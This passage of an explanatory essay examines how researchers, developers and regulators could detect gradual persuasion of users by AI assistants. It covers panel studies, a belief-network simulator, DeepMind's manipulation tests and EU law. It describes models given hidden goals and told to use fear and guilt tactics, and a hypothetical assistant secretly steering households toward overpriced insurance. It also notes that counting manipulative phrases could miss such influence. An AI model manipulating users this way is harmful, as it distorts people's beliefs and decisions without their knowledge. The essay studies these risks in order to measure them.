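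Comparing people who heard many leaning answers with people who heard few is unreliable. Someone who asks her speaker about rents every week may be looking for a flat, and the search may change her view of rent control more than the answers do. The UBI experiment's comparison of people who had recently given the chatbot an opening has the same weakness.

Velez and colleagues also used a method that a panel could use. They replayed each person's conversations from before the experiment through the chatbot with its persuasive instruction, and calculated how often it would have argued its side. People with higher predicted rates later had more persuasive conversations.

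When a company updates its assistant, panel researchers could put each member's old questions to the new version, which can't have influenced them, and count the answers that lean to one side. They could then see whether the members with the highest counts, and so the highest predicted dose, change their views most. People who ask about rents differ from people who ask about football, so the researchers would also need to check whether the groups' views were already changing differently before the update, as in a rollout.

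Recruitment is a serious weakness. Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters whom Velez and colleagues emailed signed up, and asking people to share months of kitchen conversations is a bigger request than asking them to try a new chatbot. The logs also leave out bystanders, so the panel would need to survey everyone in the household to include them.

### Simulated listeners

Simulation is much cheaper than surveying people, since a simulated listener can process a thousand remarks overnight. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, from June 2026, describes one of the more careful attempts. The researchers first collected data from 255 conversations, in each of which GPT-5 tried to persuade a different person. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages, and after the conversation.

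| Human group | Conversations | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | Talked about an unrelated topic |
| Standard | 32 | Four turns of text on a set statement |
| Personal | 106 | Two to ten turns on a decision in the participant's own life |
| Audio | 24 | Spoken, with a transcript on the screen |
| Related beliefs | 84 | Also answered questions about connected beliefs |

Everyone in the last group discussed whether social media makes people stupid. About half (44) hardly changed their views, while the other 40 moved a long way towards GPT-5's side. Most of that change came early in the conversation, and some of it reversed before the end.

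The simulator represents a listener as a small network of connected beliefs. For example, someone's view that short videos damage attention affects how far they agree that social media makes people stupid. A language model splits each message into separate claims. It rates how strongly each one supports the persuader's side, how relevant it is to each belief, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority, since the simulated listeners respond differently to each. For a supportive claim, the simulator then updates the odds of a belief:

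new odds = old odds × (1 + force × support)

Force combines the claim's relevance with how well its style suits the listener. If force is 0.25 and support is 0.8, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2, so a listener who was 50% sure becomes about 55% sure. The change spreads through the network to the main statement, and the language model writes the listener's reply.

An AI judge gave these simulated conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, about the same as real ones (80) and well above those with an ordinary language model playing the listener (65). The ordinary model was also too easy to persuade. It moved further when the persuader merely repeated that the statement was true than when GPT-5 argued for it. But a more direct test compared simulated listeners with real people who had started from similar beliefs, and there the network's average error was only very slightly lower than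 the ordinary model's (0.143 versus 0.145), a difference that comes from one topic.

None of this can show what happens over a year, because every human conversation lasted ten minutes at most and nobody returned for another. The worked example ends the year at 0.07 SD or 0.73 SD depending on how much of a shift remains after a month, which the data don't measure.

The update rule also doesn't include forgetting. If an undecided simulated listener heard one claim like the one above in each of the worked example's 36 leaning remarks, the odds would rise by a factor of 1.2 each time, and the listener would finish the year 99.9% sure. A researcher could add a rate of forgetting, but would have to take it from other studies, and the forecast would then depend mostly on that number.

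People tend to rate claims as truer when they hear them repeated over weeks. The researchers treat resistance to bare repetition as a sign that their simulator is realistic, which is sensible for a four-turn conversation, but a simulator chosen for that resistance could miss one of the likelier routes to slow persuasion.

Simulated listeners are still useful for deciding what to test on people. If a new version of an assistant shifts the simulated listeners' views much more than the old one did, that is a good reason to survey real users. However, the results depend on the simulator. In a ranking of six persuaders, the one that only repeated the statement came last when the network was the listener, but first or second when ordinary language models were.

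### What developers test before release

Google DeepMind has the most developed published test for manipulation. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tracks (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions", where severe harm could reasonably result. That wording could cover influence over repeated use. But the company calls the threshold exploratory, and it cites the slower pace of harm as one reason not to impose burdensome security on such models.

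According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and it did not reach the framework's threshold. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Across nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others exchanged typed messages with a model that had a hidden goal, and for half of this group the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. The researchers measured beliefs immediately afterwards, along with actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

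In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions often had similar effects on people, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A company that monitored its assistant by counting manipulative phrases could therefore miss a change in the assistant's influence. The effects also varied by subject and country. They were largest in finance and smallest in health, so a reassuring result about supplements is weak evidence about politics.

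The tests covered one text conversation per person. The framework provides for monitoring after release, but mainly of incidents, and slow drift may never produce one. A new version needs a fresh assessment only if it is materially more capable, so an update that biased Gemini toward one side without making it more capable might not require one. The framework also defines misuse as the work of "threat actors", a term that doesn't obviously include the company that runs the assistant.

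OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates its models in those three areas. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation in its capability tests.

Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy had no threshold for persuasion. In 2024 the company measured persuasion by asking people for their views before and after they read a single argument, and its later tests of political even-handedness examine the model's replies rather than their effect on people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has gone further in measuring human reactions. Its researchers helped run the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included a follow-up a month later.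 That follow-up can show how long the effect of one conversation lasts, but not the effect of many conversations.

Developers have studied repeated use, but not as a condition of release. Google DeepMind followed people for five days, and MIT and OpenAI followed people for 28 days, but these trials covered relationships, loneliness and dependence, not public issues.

### Whether the law covers gradual change

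The most directly relevant law is the European Union's AI Act. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Akbulut and colleagues note that the ban applies only if the technique causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

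Slow persuasion fits this definition poorly. A listener whose view of rent control shifts by 0.03 SD may never make a different decision because of it, and any harm would be hard to identify. It is also hard to call a slant a purposeful technique if it arose by accident in training.

The ban could still apply, though, because it covers harm to groups as well as individuals, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. A company that secretly had its assistant steer a million households towards overpriced insurance might well break the law, even if each remark was trivial. The ban would be harder to apply to an assistant that caused a small shift in an election, because the preamble's examples of significant harm concern health and money.

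Holdback groups and rollouts produce averages, so it would also be hard to prove that an assistant had persuaded a particular person. A regulator might be able to prove that an assistant shifted the opinions of 40,000 drivers by an average of half a point without being able to name one driver whose mind it changed.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses the problem more directly. This voluntary code, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most powerful models comply with the AI Act, and it lists harmful manipulation among four risks to assess. Its description of that risk includes damage to democratic processes and influence on large populations, through repeated exchanges, that people can't reasonably detect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine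 developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act's rules.

But the code covers models, while a bias can come from the product built on one. If a smart-speaker company instructs another developer's model to favour one side, the developer's assessment may never cover that instruction. The code also doesn't require anyone to measure users' attitudes over a year.

Researchers' rights to data have similar gaps. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, and the detailed rules have applied since October 2025. A voice assistant in a speaker or dashboard doesn't clearly belong to either category. The EU's Data Act mentions virtual assistants, but it covers data from using them with a connected product. That would include a request to dim the lights but probably not a question about rent control.

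European privacy law is more useful because it lets people get a copy of their personal data, which they can donate to a panel. Some American states, including California, give residents a similar right. US federal law has no general ban on AI manipulation and gives researchers no right to see a company's usage data, although regulators can act against deceptive practices such as undisclosed paid recommendations. None of these laws clearly gives outside researchers a right to know which households a company held back from an update or which cars it updated first.
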